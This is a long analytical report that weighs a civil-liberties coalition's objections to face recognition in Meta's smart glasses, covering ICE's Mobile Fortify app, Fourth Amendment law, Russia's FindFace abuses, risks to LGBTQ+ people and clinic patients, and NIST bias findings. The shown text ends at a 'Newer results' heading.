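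CBP and its parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), did not respond to press questions about the raid. Anonymous DHS sources told Biometric Update that agents may not use personal recording devices on duty. Under CBP's rules, agents must record encounters on agency-issued cameras and upload the footage to an approved system. One source suspected that the agent's superiors had reprimanded him, though "not for what he did, but for getting caught".

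Better evidence of recording comes from Charlotte, North Carolina, where a Border Patrol agent wore the glasses at a raid with the capture light on, according to 404 Media's *Border Patrol Agent Recorded Raid with Meta’s Ray-Ban Smart Glasses*. CBP, which includes the Border Patrol, told the outlet that it had no arrangement with Meta and did not allow employees to record on personal devices. The coalition was right to refer to "agents" in the plural. *DHS wants to build AI smart glasses using the facial recognition tech* (Gioino, 2026) reports that people had spotted ICE agents wearing the glasses in at least six states by May 2026. In Evanston, Illinois, Border Patrol agents filmed protesters with them.

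None of these agents is known to have used the glasses for face recognition, but the sightings show that some agents will bring their own glasses to work and record with them despite the rules. If Meta switched on NameTag, agents could start using it without CBP buying anything.

### How agents use Mobile Fortify

Federal agents use face recognition on the street through a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which ICE launched in June 2025. In a leaked email, the agency told officers to use it on people "whose identity ICE officers do not know", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. An officer points the phone at someone's face, and the app shows the person's biographical details and whether they have a removal order, as Cox (2026) describes in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*.

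According to a DHS privacy document from February 2025, the app first sends the photo to CBP's Traveler Verification Service, which the agency uses to check faces at airports and borders. If the service finds no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingerprints, and the app compares them with IDENT, a DHS database that holds more than 270 million biometric records. Gioino adds that the app draws on visa and passport photos, the FBI's National Crime Information Center and state driving licence records.

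ICE does not give people a chance to decline a scan. According to the document summarised by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, agents may scan people regardless of citizenship, and ICE keeps the photos and fingerprints for 15 years, even when a photo matches nothing.

Recognising a stranger on the street is harder than checking a passenger at an airport. At the border, the Traveler Verification Service uses fixed cameras and compares each face with a gallery that CBP has prepared in advance. An agent on a pavement may have poor light and, with no list of people to expect, has to search far more faces. Suppose the software wrongly matched two people only once in a billion comparisons. With a gallery of 270 million faces, it would still find a false match for about one in four people who were not in the gallery.

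### Wrong names and lawsuits

In one case, ICE's facial recognition app gave two different names for the same detained woman, and both were wrong, according to a CBP official's testimony reported in 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. ICE has called the app's results a "definitive" determination of someone's immigration status, a claim that is hard to defend after these errors.

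Truthout's *Newly released footage highlights ICE’s use of facial recognition technology* describes what is probably the same case, from a set of arrests in Oregon. An agent testified that she had scanned a worker who had asked for a lawyer, and had found a "very similar person" named Maria. The agent was unsure whether they were the same woman, and they were not. In February 2026 a judge ruled the arrests unlawful and barred agents in Oregon from making arrests without warrants. It is somewhat reassuring that the agent did not treat the result as definitive, but her testimony also suggests that agents use the app on people they have already detained and then have to guess what the result means.

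One or two cases are too few to estimate an error rate. Agents had used Mobile Fortify more than 100,000 times by January 2026, according to a lawsuit by Illinois and Chicago that Gioino cites. That is several hundred scans a day. If even 1% of the scans returned a wrong name, about a thousand people would have been affected.

Illinois argues that the 15-year storage creates an unofficial biometric registry of people inside the country, without warrants or consent, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet*. The state also objects that DHS rolled back internal safeguards, including a 2023 directive on face recognition. Gioino reports that DHS classed the app as high-risk but first deployed it without the legally required privacy assessments.

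None of this seems to have stopped agents from using the app. In late September, *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) still described it as a working tool and said it had played an "integral role" in Operation Metro Surge, the immigration campaign in Minnesota early that year. The city of Minneapolis estimates that agents made 4,000 arrests in the operation, but it is unclear how many began with a scan.

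DHS has meanwhile extended the technology to local police. In November 2025, 404 Media reported on an app for officers who carry out immigration work under agreements with ICE. After a scan, the app displays an instruction to contact ICE or let the person go. In June 2026, Cox reported plans to offer such a tool to potentially more than a thousand agencies. Nate Wessler of the ACLU, which led the April letter, told Cox that this would involve police in "immigration decisions that they are untrained for". Anderson (2026) reported for NPR that some local police already had access, in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*.

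### The government's own recognition glasses

DHS also wants its own glasses. In its fiscal 2027 budget request, the department said it would develop "operational prototypes of smart glasses" to give agents biometric identification in the field. Klippenstein reported in *ICE Glasses* that the glasses could draw on federal data ranging from faces to the way people walk.

The glasses would get only part of the $7.5 million that press accounts often attach to them, because that sum would fund a wider programme that includes data analysis for immigration enforcement, according to Biometric Update's *Smart glasses and the new DHS surveillance budget*. The target date is September 2027. A DHS spokesperson said in May 2026 that the department had committed no federal funds to smart glasses of any kind, Gioino reports. The request for prototypes is an official plan, but it is still some way from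 a device that thousands of agents wear. A DHS official told 404 Media that the glasses would "supplement" Mobile Fortify, according to *ICE Plans to Develop Own Smart Glasses*.

In the Office of Senator Markey's *Letter to DHS on smart glasses*, critics of the plan warn that agents could scan people, including citizens, without their knowledge. This secrecy is the main practical difference between the glasses and Mobile Fortify, which agents use on a phone. People can usually see an agent hold up a phone, and the agent needs a free hand to do it. An agent wearing glasses could scan a whole line of protesters while seeming only to look at them.

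The plan somewhat weakens the coalition's argument about agents. If DHS succeeds, its agents will have face recognition glasses connected to government databases whether or not Meta ever releases NameTag. Until then, Meta's product would be the easiest one for an agent to get.

### Would NameTag get around the Fourth Amendment?

The coalition writes that NameTag is "primed to be coopted for police surveillance, circumventing the Fourth Amendment". That amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and normally requires the government to get a warrant for a search. But looking at something counts as a search only if it intrudes on property or on a reasonable expectation of privacy.

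Courts have traditionally found no reasonable expectation of privacy in what people show to the public. In United States v. Dionisio (1973), the Supreme Court wrote that nobody can reasonably expect "that his face will be a mystery to the world". Carlos Gimenez, a Republican congressman from Florida, made the same point about the DHS glasses, saying there is "no expectation of privacy when you're in the street", Gioino reports. A court might distinguish Dionisio because nobody in 1973 was thinking of a device that could name every face in a crowd. As the law stands, though, an agent who scans one face in public probably doesn't need a warrant, so there would be little for agents to circumvent by using NameTag.

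Courts can treat long-term tracking differently. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain a week of someone's phone location records, because they reveal so much about the person's movements. Lower courts are still deciding what else this ruling covers. In *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia considered the city's network of cameras that read number plates. The police had more than 170 of them, according to the Institute for Justice (2026), which represents the plaintiffs and said it would appeal. Judge Mark Davis ruled for the city because the cameras did not capture the whole of the plaintiffs' movements, but he thought such a system could become unconstitutional "someday", according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Finds Norfolk’s License Plate Cameras Are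 Constitutional* (2026).

The Norfolk case concerned cars and does not bind other courts, but it suggests that the coalition's claim is weak when an agent uses NameTag at a single raid. The claim is stronger if the government could collect recognition records from many people's glasses, because seven million pairs would capture much more of a person's life than 170 roadside cameras.

The Fourth Amendment also generally requires agents away from the border to have reasonable suspicion, based on specific facts, before they detain someone even briefly. Recognition from a distance would let an agent check people first and then look for a reason to stop them. Mobile Fortify can already do some of this, and its results are more useful to immigration agents because a name from Instagram doesn't show whether a person may live in the United States.

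Private helpers come closer to a real way around the amendment, which restricts only the government. A man who scanned people at a bus stop on his own initiative and sent ICE their names would not violate it. If agents had asked him to do so, a court might treat him as acting for the government. His glasses would need to match faces against a gallery of public accounts, because he could report people he already knew by name without the glasses.

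NameTag would most clearly help agents get around the government's own rules. CBP requires its agents to keep recordings in an approved system with access controls and audit logs, and DHS has to account for Mobile Fortify in privacy documents, even if they come late. An agent using NameTag on a private phone would leave no such records. The coalition could have made this argument more easily than the constitutional one.

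### What else agents would gain

NameTag would add little to agents' ability to find people they can deport. If it matched faces against public accounts, it might identify someone who crossed the border unnoticed and whose face is in no government database. But the agent would get only a name or a profile, and a search of government records for that name would probably find nothing. That would not prove the person is in the country illegally, because some citizens have neither a passport nor a driving licence.

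Social media accounts would be more useful than licence photos for watching critics of the government. An agent can identify a protester from her licence photo, but her Instagram account may also show what she thinks, who her friends are and which protest she plans to attend next. Agents can get much of this without Meta's help. ICE signed a contract in September 2025 with Clearview AI, whose gallery consists of photos taken from the web, and an agent who learns a name from Mobile Fortify can search for it on Instagram. A gallery of public accounts would mostly save agents time, though it might also help them find people who use Instagram under another name.

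Andrew Bosworth's version of NameTag, limited to people the wearer has met, could still help agents track observers, because agents meet the same observers repeatedly. An agent could tell the glasses to remember a woman who filmed one raid and get an alert when she turned up at the next. This would create a private watchlist on the agent's own phone, which a court or a journalist might never learn about. The list would be small, and other agents could not search it, but it could be enough to intimidate someone.

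Data on customers' phones and Meta's servers could be more valuable to federal agents than the feature itself. A protester who wore the glasses to a march might have come home with faceprints of the people around her on her phone, stored in the "pending" folder in the June code. Police generally need a warrant to search her phone, but border agents have more freedom to search it when she returns from a trip abroad. If Meta combined recognition with "super sensing" and kept a log of encounters on its servers, the government could demand the log with a subpoena or a warrant and learn who attended the march. This is the most serious version of the coalition's argument about government surveillance, but it depends on Meta releasing both features and combining them this way, which it has not said it will do.

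### Protesters and observers

The coalition predicts that surveillance with NameTag would deter people from speaking. The best evidence for this comes from people who observe immigration raids and from the tools agents already have.

In January 2026, Elinor Hilton and Colleen Fagan separately observed and recorded ICE operations in Maine. An agent told Hilton that if she kept coming she would be on a "domestic terrorist watchlist" and that agents would come to her house that night, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Hilton v. Noem*. Fagan filmed an agent saying, "We have a nice little database". Both women allege that agents scanned their faces, and they sued DHS in February. Fagan says she has stopped taking part in similar protests, according to Biometric Update's *Class action challenges DHS use of facial recognition against protesters*.

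Todd Lyons, the acting director of ICE, told Congress that he could not speak for the agent in the video but that "there is no database that's tracking United States citizens". The plaintiffs answered that if this was true, agents were lying about watchlists to frighten observers, according to OPB's *A new lawsuit alleges DHS illegally tracked and intimidated observers* (2026). Lyons's denial may also be narrower than it sounds, because ICE keeps photos of citizens from Mobile Fortify for 15 years and might not consider them a tracking database. In October, *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) reported on Maine court records that show how ICE's data on people can feed into CBP's screening.

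The women asked for an emergency order to stop DHS from collecting their biometric data and placing them on any watchlist. The court refused in March in its *Order denying TRO* (2026). The judge thought such an order would probably be unenforceable, but said the case raised serious constitutional issues that the court should consider more slowly, according to WGAN's *Judge rejects emergency relief request from two Maine woman suing DHS*. He therefore did not decide whether DHS had violated the women's rights. The women have since filed an amended complaint and asked for a preliminary injunction, according to Protect Democracy's *Defending Maine communities from federal surveillance and intimidation*.

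In Minnesota, several observers who followed agents by car said the agents led them to the observers' own homes to show that they knew the addresses, according to LAist. Agents can find an address by scanning a number plate, so these accounts are better evidence of surveillance in general than of face recognition. One Minnesota observer lost her membership of Global Entry, a programme that speeds up border checks, days after an agent identified her by face recognition, according to Law & Crime. The timing is suspicious, though DHS gave no reason.

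Three more observers who lost their trusted-traveller status sued in California in July, Government Executive (2026) reported. The privacy group EPIC joined them. The plaintiffs allege that DHS adopted a "secret Protester Surveillance Policy" (EPIC's *Mother Jones*, 2026) under which agents collect records on protesters and keep them for later retaliation. Hagens Berman, a law firm in the case, says agents surrounded one plaintiff's car and demanded her ID. In EPIC's *Complaint* (2026), the plaintiffs also object that the government rescinded its 2023 face recognition directive and an older privacy policy for mobile apps.

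Most of these accounts are allegations by people who are suing the government, and EPIC signed the April letter. Still, they describe something much closer to the harm the coalition predicts than its own evidence did. Fagan, for example, says she gave up lawful protest after agents scanned and threatened her. One account can't show how many others stayed home, and the people most frightened by surveillance are unlikely to join a lawsuit.

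The effect of the scan is also hard to separate from the effect of the threat. Fagan might have carried on if an agent had identified her silently. The distinction matters legally because the Supreme Court held in Laird v. Tatum (1972) that people could not sue over army surveillance just because knowing about it discouraged them from speaking; they had to show a more concrete injury. This may be why the plaintiffs stress threats and lost travel privileges. NameTag would make silent identification easier, and that is the hardest kind to challenge in court.

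### When activists identify agents

The coalition also lists "activists across the political spectrum" among those who might use the glasses to identify people, and these include activists who share the coalition's view of ICE. Identifying immigration officers is already a political issue, as Senator Marsha Blackburn's complaint to PimEyes showed.

Activists have a reasonable argument for identifying agents: many agents wear masks, and a person who wants to complain about an agent's conduct needs to know who he is. When Lyons told Congress that he could not speak for "that individual" in Fagan's video, he was able to say no more partly because the public did not know the agent's name. But a crowd can also use an agent's name to find the home he shares with his family.

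People who try to identify agents also make mistakes. Some wrongly named the Minnesota Star Tribune's publisher as a masked agent. Federal agents can check a name by comparing fingerprints, but people who share a name online have no comparable check.

NameTag would probably help activists less than PimEyes does. Masks would often prevent it from recognizing agents, and a gallery of public accounts would miss agents who keep theirs private. If an observer had once seen an agent without a mask, Bosworth's version could link that agent's appearance at one raid to his appearance at another, or in a supermarket the following week. Agents who feared this would have another reason to cover their faces, which Democrats in Congress want them to stop doing.

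By including activists, the coalition avoids an obvious charge of inconsistency. Keeping face recognition out of Meta's glasses would deny the tool to ICE's opponents as well as to ICE. The effect would be unequal, however, because agents would still have Mobile Fortify, while activists would have only commercial face search engines.

### Meta's dealings with ICE and CBP

Meta has not publicly answered the coalition's demand that it disclose its dealings with ICE and CBP. Its comments on NameTag since April have been about the feature and the reporting on it.

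CBP told 404 Media that it had no arrangement with Meta, and after the Los Angeles raid Biometric Update found no evidence that DHS had bought the glasses or connected Meta's systems to its biometric programmes. Agents who wear the glasses therefore seem to have bought them privately. This makes a secret supply deal less likely, but immigrants and protesters still can't tell from it whether either agency has ever asked Meta for recordings from its customers' glasses.

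## LGBTQ+ people, clinic patients and contested workplaces

A protester outside an abortion clinic mostly doesn't know the names of the people he sees there. If face recognition gave him a patient's name, he would learn something private about a particular person, because being at the clinic is itself sensitive. The same applies to a man seen leaving a gay bar, and to a woman in a pornographic video, where the image is sensitive rather than the place. EPIC made this argument against NameTag in February 2026 and applied it to places of worship, support groups, medical clinics and protests.

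### From a face at the door to a fact about health

Suppose 100 people enter an abortion clinic in North Carolina one day: 50 patients, 30 companions and 20 staff. A protester wearing the glasses looks at a woman getting out of a car, and the software matches her face to a public Instagram account. Based on the head count alone, the chance that she is a patient is 50%. Staff come every day, so after a week he can rule them out, and the chance rises to 50 in 80, or about 63%. If half of the companions are men, he can rule out those 15 as well, and the chance rises to 50 in 65, or about 77%.

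North Carolina allows abortion until 12 weeks and six days of pregnancy and requires two in-person visits, according to Mother Jones' *Inside the Latest and Scariest Iteration of America's Endless Abortion Wars* (2026). He can therefore infer that a patient there is probably in roughly the first three months of a pregnancy she wants to end. He may also learn from her account who her mother is and where she works.

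Meta could not prevent this by having the glasses show only a name, because the protester at the door can already see that the woman is entering the clinic. In the example, almost one in four of the women he took for patients would actually be accompanying a friend or relative, and a message to their families could hurt them as much as it would hurt a patient.

### FindFace

The closest precedent for a NameTag that matches faces to public accounts is FindFace, an app that the Russian company NTechLab released in February 2016. According to Frankle's *How Russia's New Facial Recognition App Could End Anonymity* (2016), a user uploaded a photo of a stranger, and the software compared the face with the profile pictures on VKontakte (VK), the most popular social network in the Russian-speaking world. It returned the most similar pictures, each linked to a profile with a name and contact details.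 NTechLab had probably built this gallery by downloading the pictures from VK one by one. VK made every profile picture public, so people could stay out of the gallery only by deleting their profiles.

FindFace had 500,000 registered users within about two months, and they had made almost three million searches, according to The Hacker News' *This App Lets You Find Anyone's Social Profile* (2016). The app identified people with about 70% reliability, according to a Guardian report summarised in Privacy International's *Facial recognition app may end public anonymity in Russia*.

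The developers promoted FindFace as a way to make friends. In early April 2016 an artist, Egor Tsvetkov, photographed passengers on the St Petersburg metro and used the app to match them to their profiles, to warn people how invasive it was. Three days after the media covered his project, users of Dvach, an anonymous Russian forum, began using FindFace to identify women who had appeared in pornography. Global Voices' *Facial Recognition Service Becomes a Weapon Against Russian Porn Actresses* (2016) describes how they saved copies of the women's VK pages, in case the women deleted them, and messaged the women's families and friends about it. They also targeted women who advertised on a prostitution website. The participants claimed to be morally outraged but also complained that such women ignored men like them.

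Two months later, a stranger used FindFace to identify a woman from a video of her in the toilet of a Moscow coffee shop, then messaged her on VK to tell her about the recording, according to Meduza's *The end of privacy* (2016).

FindFace's founder, Maxim Perlin, said he had no way to stop people from using the service to harass women. He pointed out that distributing pornography illegally was a felony in Russia, and offered to help find the users responsible. After a complaint from an anti-sexist community, VK quickly banned the group where participants were collecting links to the saved pages. But the ban could not undo the messages already sent, and the participants had copied the pages so that they would survive deletion.

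Bellingcat's *Using the New Russian Facial Recognition Site SearchFace* (2019) reports that NTechLab took the public service offline in September 2018 to offer "solutions tailored for government and business". One customer was the Moscow government, which put the software into the city's 200,000 cameras, according to AlgorithmWatch's *War Crimes OSINT, Harassment, Doxxing Police and Protesters*. A lawyer told AlgorithmWatch that police also use the cameras to help abusive husbands trace wives who have fled to the capital, and that a husband only has to report his wife missing.

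SearchFace, a replacement open to the public, appeared within five months, in February 2019. A tester found pictures of himself from a friend's wedding on a locked VK account, according to Meduza's *Creeped out by Facebook's algorithms* (2019). Dvach users also began using a similar service, FindClone. AlgorithmWatch found forum users offering spare searches to others and sharing advice on exposing women in the sex industry, such as writing to their children's school friends.

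### How close is the precedent?

If NameTag covered public accounts, a match would lead to a person's social network account, where the wearer could often find that person's friends and relatives. This was the feature that did the most damage in Russia.

Instagram users could make their accounts private, a protection that VK users lacked. This protection is less useful to people who need a public account to earn a living, such as drag artists and many sex workers.

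The Dvach users also worked from pictures on a screen, whereas Meta designed NameTag for faces in front of the glasses. But Meta's code recognised a photograph when Buchodi tested it, so a wearer might be able to identify a performer by looking at a video on a laptop. Meta could prevent this with liveness detection, which the Rank One licence covered, but nobody outside the company knows whether Meta planned to use it in NameTag.

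Frankle thought in 2016 that a FindFace for Facebook was unlikely, because the site restricted automated downloading and would cut off anyone who tried to collect its pictures. Those restrictions wouldn't matter if Meta built the gallery itself. But Meta would know which wearer had made each match if it kept records, and could ban people who used the feature for harassment, whereas VK could only respond to the harm done with an app that someone else ran.

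Andrew Bosworth's version of face recognition would identify only people the wearer has met or chosen to add, so it would have been almost useless to the Dvach users, who had presumably never met the women.

FindFace, a consumer product of this kind, attracted organised abuse within about two months of its release. Nobody seems to have counted the women targeted, and a small group could have run the whole campaign, so the case doesn't show how common the abuse was. One Russian feminist told AlgorithmWatch that people who want to hound women managed it long before these tools. In 2020, Dvach users exposed the actresses in a pornographic horror film, and there is no sign that they used face recognition. She is probably right about the most determined harassers, but the cast of a well-known film is presumably much easier to trace than a woman in an anonymous video, and FindFace made such women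 easy to trace too.

The coalition's letter does not use this case and never mentions sex workers, although its signatories include Decrim NY, Decriminalize Sex Work and the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association. Sex workers have the clearest record of identification by strangers among all the groups it might endanger.

### Outing and the GLAAD figures

Outing someone means revealing without their consent that they are LGBTQ+. The coalition writes that it can have "devastating personal and safety consequences", and supports its concern with figures from two reports by GLAAD. The figures on violence come from GLAAD's tracker of anti-LGBTQ incidents. The coalition's summary differs in several ways from what GLAAD's *Anti-LGBTQ Extremism Reporting Tracker* (2025) and GLAAD's announcement of the findings (2025) contain:

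| | The coalition's letter | GLAAD's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2024 | 1 May 2024 to 1 May 2025 |
| Trend | "Dramatic increase" | All incidents down 20%; anti-trans incidents up 14% |
| What it counts | Hate crime incidents | Criminal and non-criminal acts, 932 in total |
| Injuries and deaths | At least 84 and 10 | 84 and 10, of which at least 26 and one from anti-trans hate specifically |
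| Share against trans and gender non-conforming people | Over half | 52% (485 incidents) |

The mistake about the trend probably comes from the title of GLAAD's announcement, which refers to a dramatic rise in anti-*trans* incidents. Axios' *Trans community most targeted in anti-LGBTQ+ incidents, GLAAD data shows* (2025) reported both trends correctly.

GLAAD has since counted 1,042 incidents in 2025, up from 984 in 2024, according to *The ALERT Desk* (2026). The same page reports a 10% rise in anti-trans incidents, from 485 in 2024 to 532 in 2025. But GLAAD had earlier given 485 as the number for the year to May 2025, so the two periods it compared may overlap.

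All these counts depend heavily on who reports what. GLAAD relies on victims, news stories, social media posts, partner organisations and police. The Williams Institute (2026), a research centre at UCLA, notes that California's justice department recorded 73 anti-transgender hate crime events statewide in 2024, while Los Angeles County alone recorded 102 anti-transgender hate crimes, the most in its history. The county also collects reports from schools, universities and community groups. The danger to trans people does seem to be growing, but it is uncertain by how much.

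The tracker contains almost nothing about identification, which is a bigger problem for the coalition. Of the 932 incidents, 208 targeted Pride flags and other symbols, which a vandal can attack without knowing anybody's name. GLAAD also counts attacks on people whom the attacker merely perceived to be LGBTQ, and someone who picks victims by their appearance doesn't need face recognition. The announcement mentions outing only as a reason victims may not report incidents.

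Hostile people are more likely to misuse NameTag when not knowing someone's name is what stops them from doing harm. For example, a stranger who sees a man leave a gay bar and would like to tell his employer needs to know who he is, whereas someone who shouts at a couple holding hands often does not need their names. Face recognition is therefore most dangerous to people whose appearance does not reveal that they are LGBTQ+, such as a teacher who is out to his friends but not at work, or a trans woman whose old account still shows her former name.

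The nearest documented case again comes from Dvach, where someone asked a FindClone user to identify a teenager with a rainbow backpack who had given an interview at a demonstration. This is a single request, and it is unknown whether anyone found the teenager, but it is closer to what the coalition fears than anything in GLAAD's statistics. Acquisti and colleagues also matched anonymous dating profiles to Facebook photos, which shows that outing people with software is technically possible.

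The coalition correctly quotes its other figure, that 75% of LGBTQ respondents to a survey said harmful content had increased since Meta loosened its hate speech rules. But the figure is weak evidence of an increase. Sherman, Toledo and Garfield (2025), in *More Hate, Fewer Protections*, recruited 7,032 respondents in 86 countries through the sponsoring organisations' mailing lists and social media. They acknowledge the results are "not generalizable to all Meta users". People who follow GLAAD or UltraViolet had probably heard those groups criticise the new rules, which could have affected what they noticed. Meta reported that the amount of violating content had "largely remained unchanged" for most problem areas, though GLAAD points out that outsiders can't check its numbers.

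The survey asked about posts and did not cover strangers identifying people by their faces. It is still relevant to what could happen after a match, because an Instagram account gives a hostile wearer a way to reach the person. Among LGBTQ respondents, 27% reported gender-based or sexual violence on Meta's platforms, a category that includes stalking and harassment.

### Religious minorities

The coalition devotes one sentence to religion and cites no evidence. Its reference to "visible" religious minorities is odd, because a bigot can already see a turban or a headscarf. Learning the person's name would help him continue the harassment later, online or at their home. But as with outing, recognition reveals most about people whose religion is not visible, such as a convert who goes to a mosque without telling her family. Services take place at fixed times, so someone who stood outside wearing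 the glasses for a few weeks could tell regular worshippers from visitors.

### Abortion and IVF clinics

Evidence about abortion clinics fits the coalition's prediction much better, because activists there already collect details that could identify patients. In Charlotte, North Carolina, a Mother Jones photographer took a picture of a member of Love Life, an evangelical group, copying down the number plate of every car that entered A Preferred Women's Health Center. The clinic's director estimates that up to 20,000 protesters come each year. Brown tarpaulins hang around the grounds to hide patients, most of whom wait in their cars.

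Some protesters use license plates to frighten people. One in North Carolina told a patient, "I see you drove in from Alabama, where abortion is illegal," according to a clinic escort's account published by the SPLC, a civil rights group that monitors extremism. At an Illinois clinic where more than 80% of patients come from other states, protesters sometimes shout out patients' out-of-state plates, according to States Newsroom's *Abortion surveillance isn't new but monitoring has increased post Dobbs, activists say* (2024).

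Love Life's director told Mother Jones that the group opposes "vigilante justice". Activists have long denied using such records to harass or contact patients. They say the records help them track doctors and see whether their protests stop women from returning for an abortion, according to a 2022 MIT Technology Review article quoted by Talking Points Memo. But to know whether a woman has returned, the activists must be able to recognise her or her car, even if their denial is sincere. In the same article, Nate Wessler of the ACLU warned that private groups could run face recognition on footage from clinics.

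Private citizens can't normally get a driver's name from a number plate, because federal law restricts access to vehicle owners' records. Face recognition could supply the name, and could also identify passengers. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Roadblock to Care* argues that keeping lists by hand used to limit how many patients activists could track, and that automated plate readers have removed that limit. The group signed the April letter, so it isn't an independent source, but its reasoning is sound and applies equally to faces.

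Activists have also reached patients without standing outside clinics. The Veritas Society, an anti-abortion organisation, used phone location data to send advertisements to people who had visited any of 600 Planned Parenthood sites in 48 states, according to Senator Ron Wyden's office (*Wyden Reveals Phone Data Used to Target Abortion Misinformation*, 2024). In Wisconsin alone, it delivered 14.3 million advertisements in 2020, including on Facebook and Instagram, Common Dreams reports. Protesters wearing smart glasses could not reach that many people. But a photo of a patient at the clinic with her name attached would tell her family where she had been, which a targeted advertisement doesn't do.

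The tarpaulins would block the view from smart glasses as well as cameras, but not once the wearer is inside the clinic. *Anti-Abortion Extremists Faking Care for Unauthorized Surveillance*, an article by C.A. Goldberg, a law firm that represents providers, describes a rise in activists who pose as patients, record secretly inside clinics and post the videos. Smart glasses would be well suited to this, and a feature that names people would have plenty of time in a waiting room to get a clear view of each face.

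Clinic patients are therefore a stronger example for the coalition than its letter suggests, since it cites no evidence about them. People with a motive to identify patients already wait at clinic entrances and write down what they can, but they usually lack names. That they would use names against patients remains a prediction. Limiting recognition to people the wearer has met would protect most patients, especially those who travel from another state, but not a woman whose neighbour is among the protesters.

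It would do less for staff, because protesters see them every working day and might be able to add them to their galleries. Threats against clinic workers have risen sharply. The National Abortion Federation's *2025 Violence & Disruption Report* counts 81 death threats and threats of harm in 2025, up from 38 in 2024, and 40 cases of stalking, up from 19. Assaults rose less, from 19 to 23 or 25 (the report gives both numbers). Reported picketing fell by half, but the federation, which represents providers, thinks many clinics no longer bother to report it.

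In the federation's report, harassing messages and calls rose from 1,899 in 2024 to 69,740, but 65,235 of them came from a single campaign against a health centre in Boulder, Colorado, over a sex education camp. Without that campaign the total would be 4,505, still more than double the 2024 figure. The federation also warns that clinic closures since the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade in 2022 have made comparisons between years less reliable.

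The federation attributes the rise in threats and stalking partly to the personal information available online, and says that people who make threats now target employees rather than facilities. This supports the coalition's case because harassers evidently want to know who works in a clinic, but it also weakens the case because they are already finding out without Meta's glasses.

All of this concerns abortion. The coalition also mentions opponents of IVF, but cites no case of anyone photographing or identifying fertility patients. Entering a fertility clinic would be at least as strong a sign that someone is seeking fertility treatment as entering an abortion clinic is of seeking an abortion, since few people visit a fertility clinic for any other reason. The person most likely to misuse that information might be an employer rather than a protester, because an employer who learned that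 a woman was having IVF could guess that she hoped to take maternity leave.

### Executives, officials and people in disputed jobs

The coalition also worries that activists would harass company executives. In December 2024 a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, as he walked to an investor conference in Manhattan. The murder shows that such hostility can be lethal, but it is weak evidence for the coalition's prediction about NameTag. Companies publish photos of their chief executives, so someone planning an attack can memorise the face. The glasses would make more difference to less prominent managers, whom an angry customer at the next table would not otherwise recognise.

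Face recognition would also take more anonymity from political aides than from elected officials, whose names are already public. GLAAD counted 181 anti-LGBTQ incidents against state and local government in the year to May 2025, up 57%. In June 2025 a gunman killed Melissa Hortman, a former speaker of the Minnesota House of Representatives, and her husband at home, and wounded a state senator and the senator's wife. Mother Jones reports that the man charged had a list of dozens of targets, including other Democratic politicians and abortion care workers. To find Hortman at home, the gunman needed her address more than her face.

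The coalition's most convincing example here, though also its vaguest, is ordinary people whose employers or fields "have been the subject of controversy". The National Abortion Federation reports that two activist groups prevented a clinic from opening in Beverly Hills after targeting its landlord and city officials. The groups have since harassed construction workers at other clinics and pursued one clinic's landlord at his other business. A builder's name is not on the clinic's website, and he may be on site for only a few weeks. If activists at the gate could identify him by matching his face to a public account, they could follow him to his next job.

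Some political activists could also share a person's identity with their followers. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that news influencers in the United States already film their opponents with Meta glasses. If an influencer could add a name to a video, thousands of followers would know whom to contact, and the influencer would not have to threaten anyone.

After police officers in Moscow beat demonstrators in July 2019, an anti-corruption project published the names and VK profiles of officers photographed there. According to AlgorithmWatch, one researcher suggested that the project had used FindClone and the image search of Yandex, a Russian search engine. Several officers complained of threats, and a few days later a website began naming the demonstrators in return. The officers responded by wearing masks and tinted helmets. The same method works just as well on a builder or a nurse,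 even if many people will feel that officers who beat protesters should be identifiable, and most people can't hide their faces at work.

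## Wrong matches and racial bias

Most of the harms described so far would follow from a correct match, but the coalition also argues that face recognition often misidentifies people. In the letter that the ACLU of Massachusetts published, the signatories call the technology "unreliable" and write that it is more likely to misidentify Black and East Asian faces than white ones. They add that such errors have led to false arrests of Black people.

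### The 2019 test

The coalition's source is a study by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. The photos came from US mugshots, immigration applications, visa applications and border crossings. The researchers counted false matches separately from misses, in which the software fails to recognise the same person in two photos.

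False match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In the immigration application photos, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men, and children and old people had more than the middle-aged. Miss rates usually varied by a factor of less than three and followed a different pattern. In mugshots, for example, the software missed Black people least often.

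The coalition therefore reports the main finding correctly but leaves out some important exceptions. Several algorithms from China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the bias depends partly on whose photos a developer trains on. The coalition also lists Indigenous people among those at risk without mentioning that American Indians had the highest false match rates of any group in the mugshots, which would have helped its case.

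These figures mostly come from one-to-one comparisons, whereas NameTag would search a gallery. NIST found more false matches for African American women in one-to-many searches of 1.6 million mugshots, according to its summary, which Price reproduced in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (2019). But some of the most accurate search algorithms, including one from the French company IDEMIA, had no detectable differences between groups.

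*The Critics Were Wrong*, by the technology think tank ITIF, emphasized this exception. It also pointed out that the worst algorithms missed up to 99% of true matches, and that NIST tests whatever developers submit, including software nobody sells. ITIF is right that results for 189 algorithms are weak evidence of how any particular product performs. By the same reasoning, IDEMIA's good results are weak evidence of how NameTag performs, and there is no known public test of how Meta's models perform by race.

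Grother and colleagues also used no photos from the internet or surveillance video. Most of their pictures were posed portraits, so the software would probably do worse on a face that the glasses captured from the side in a dim bar.

### Newer results

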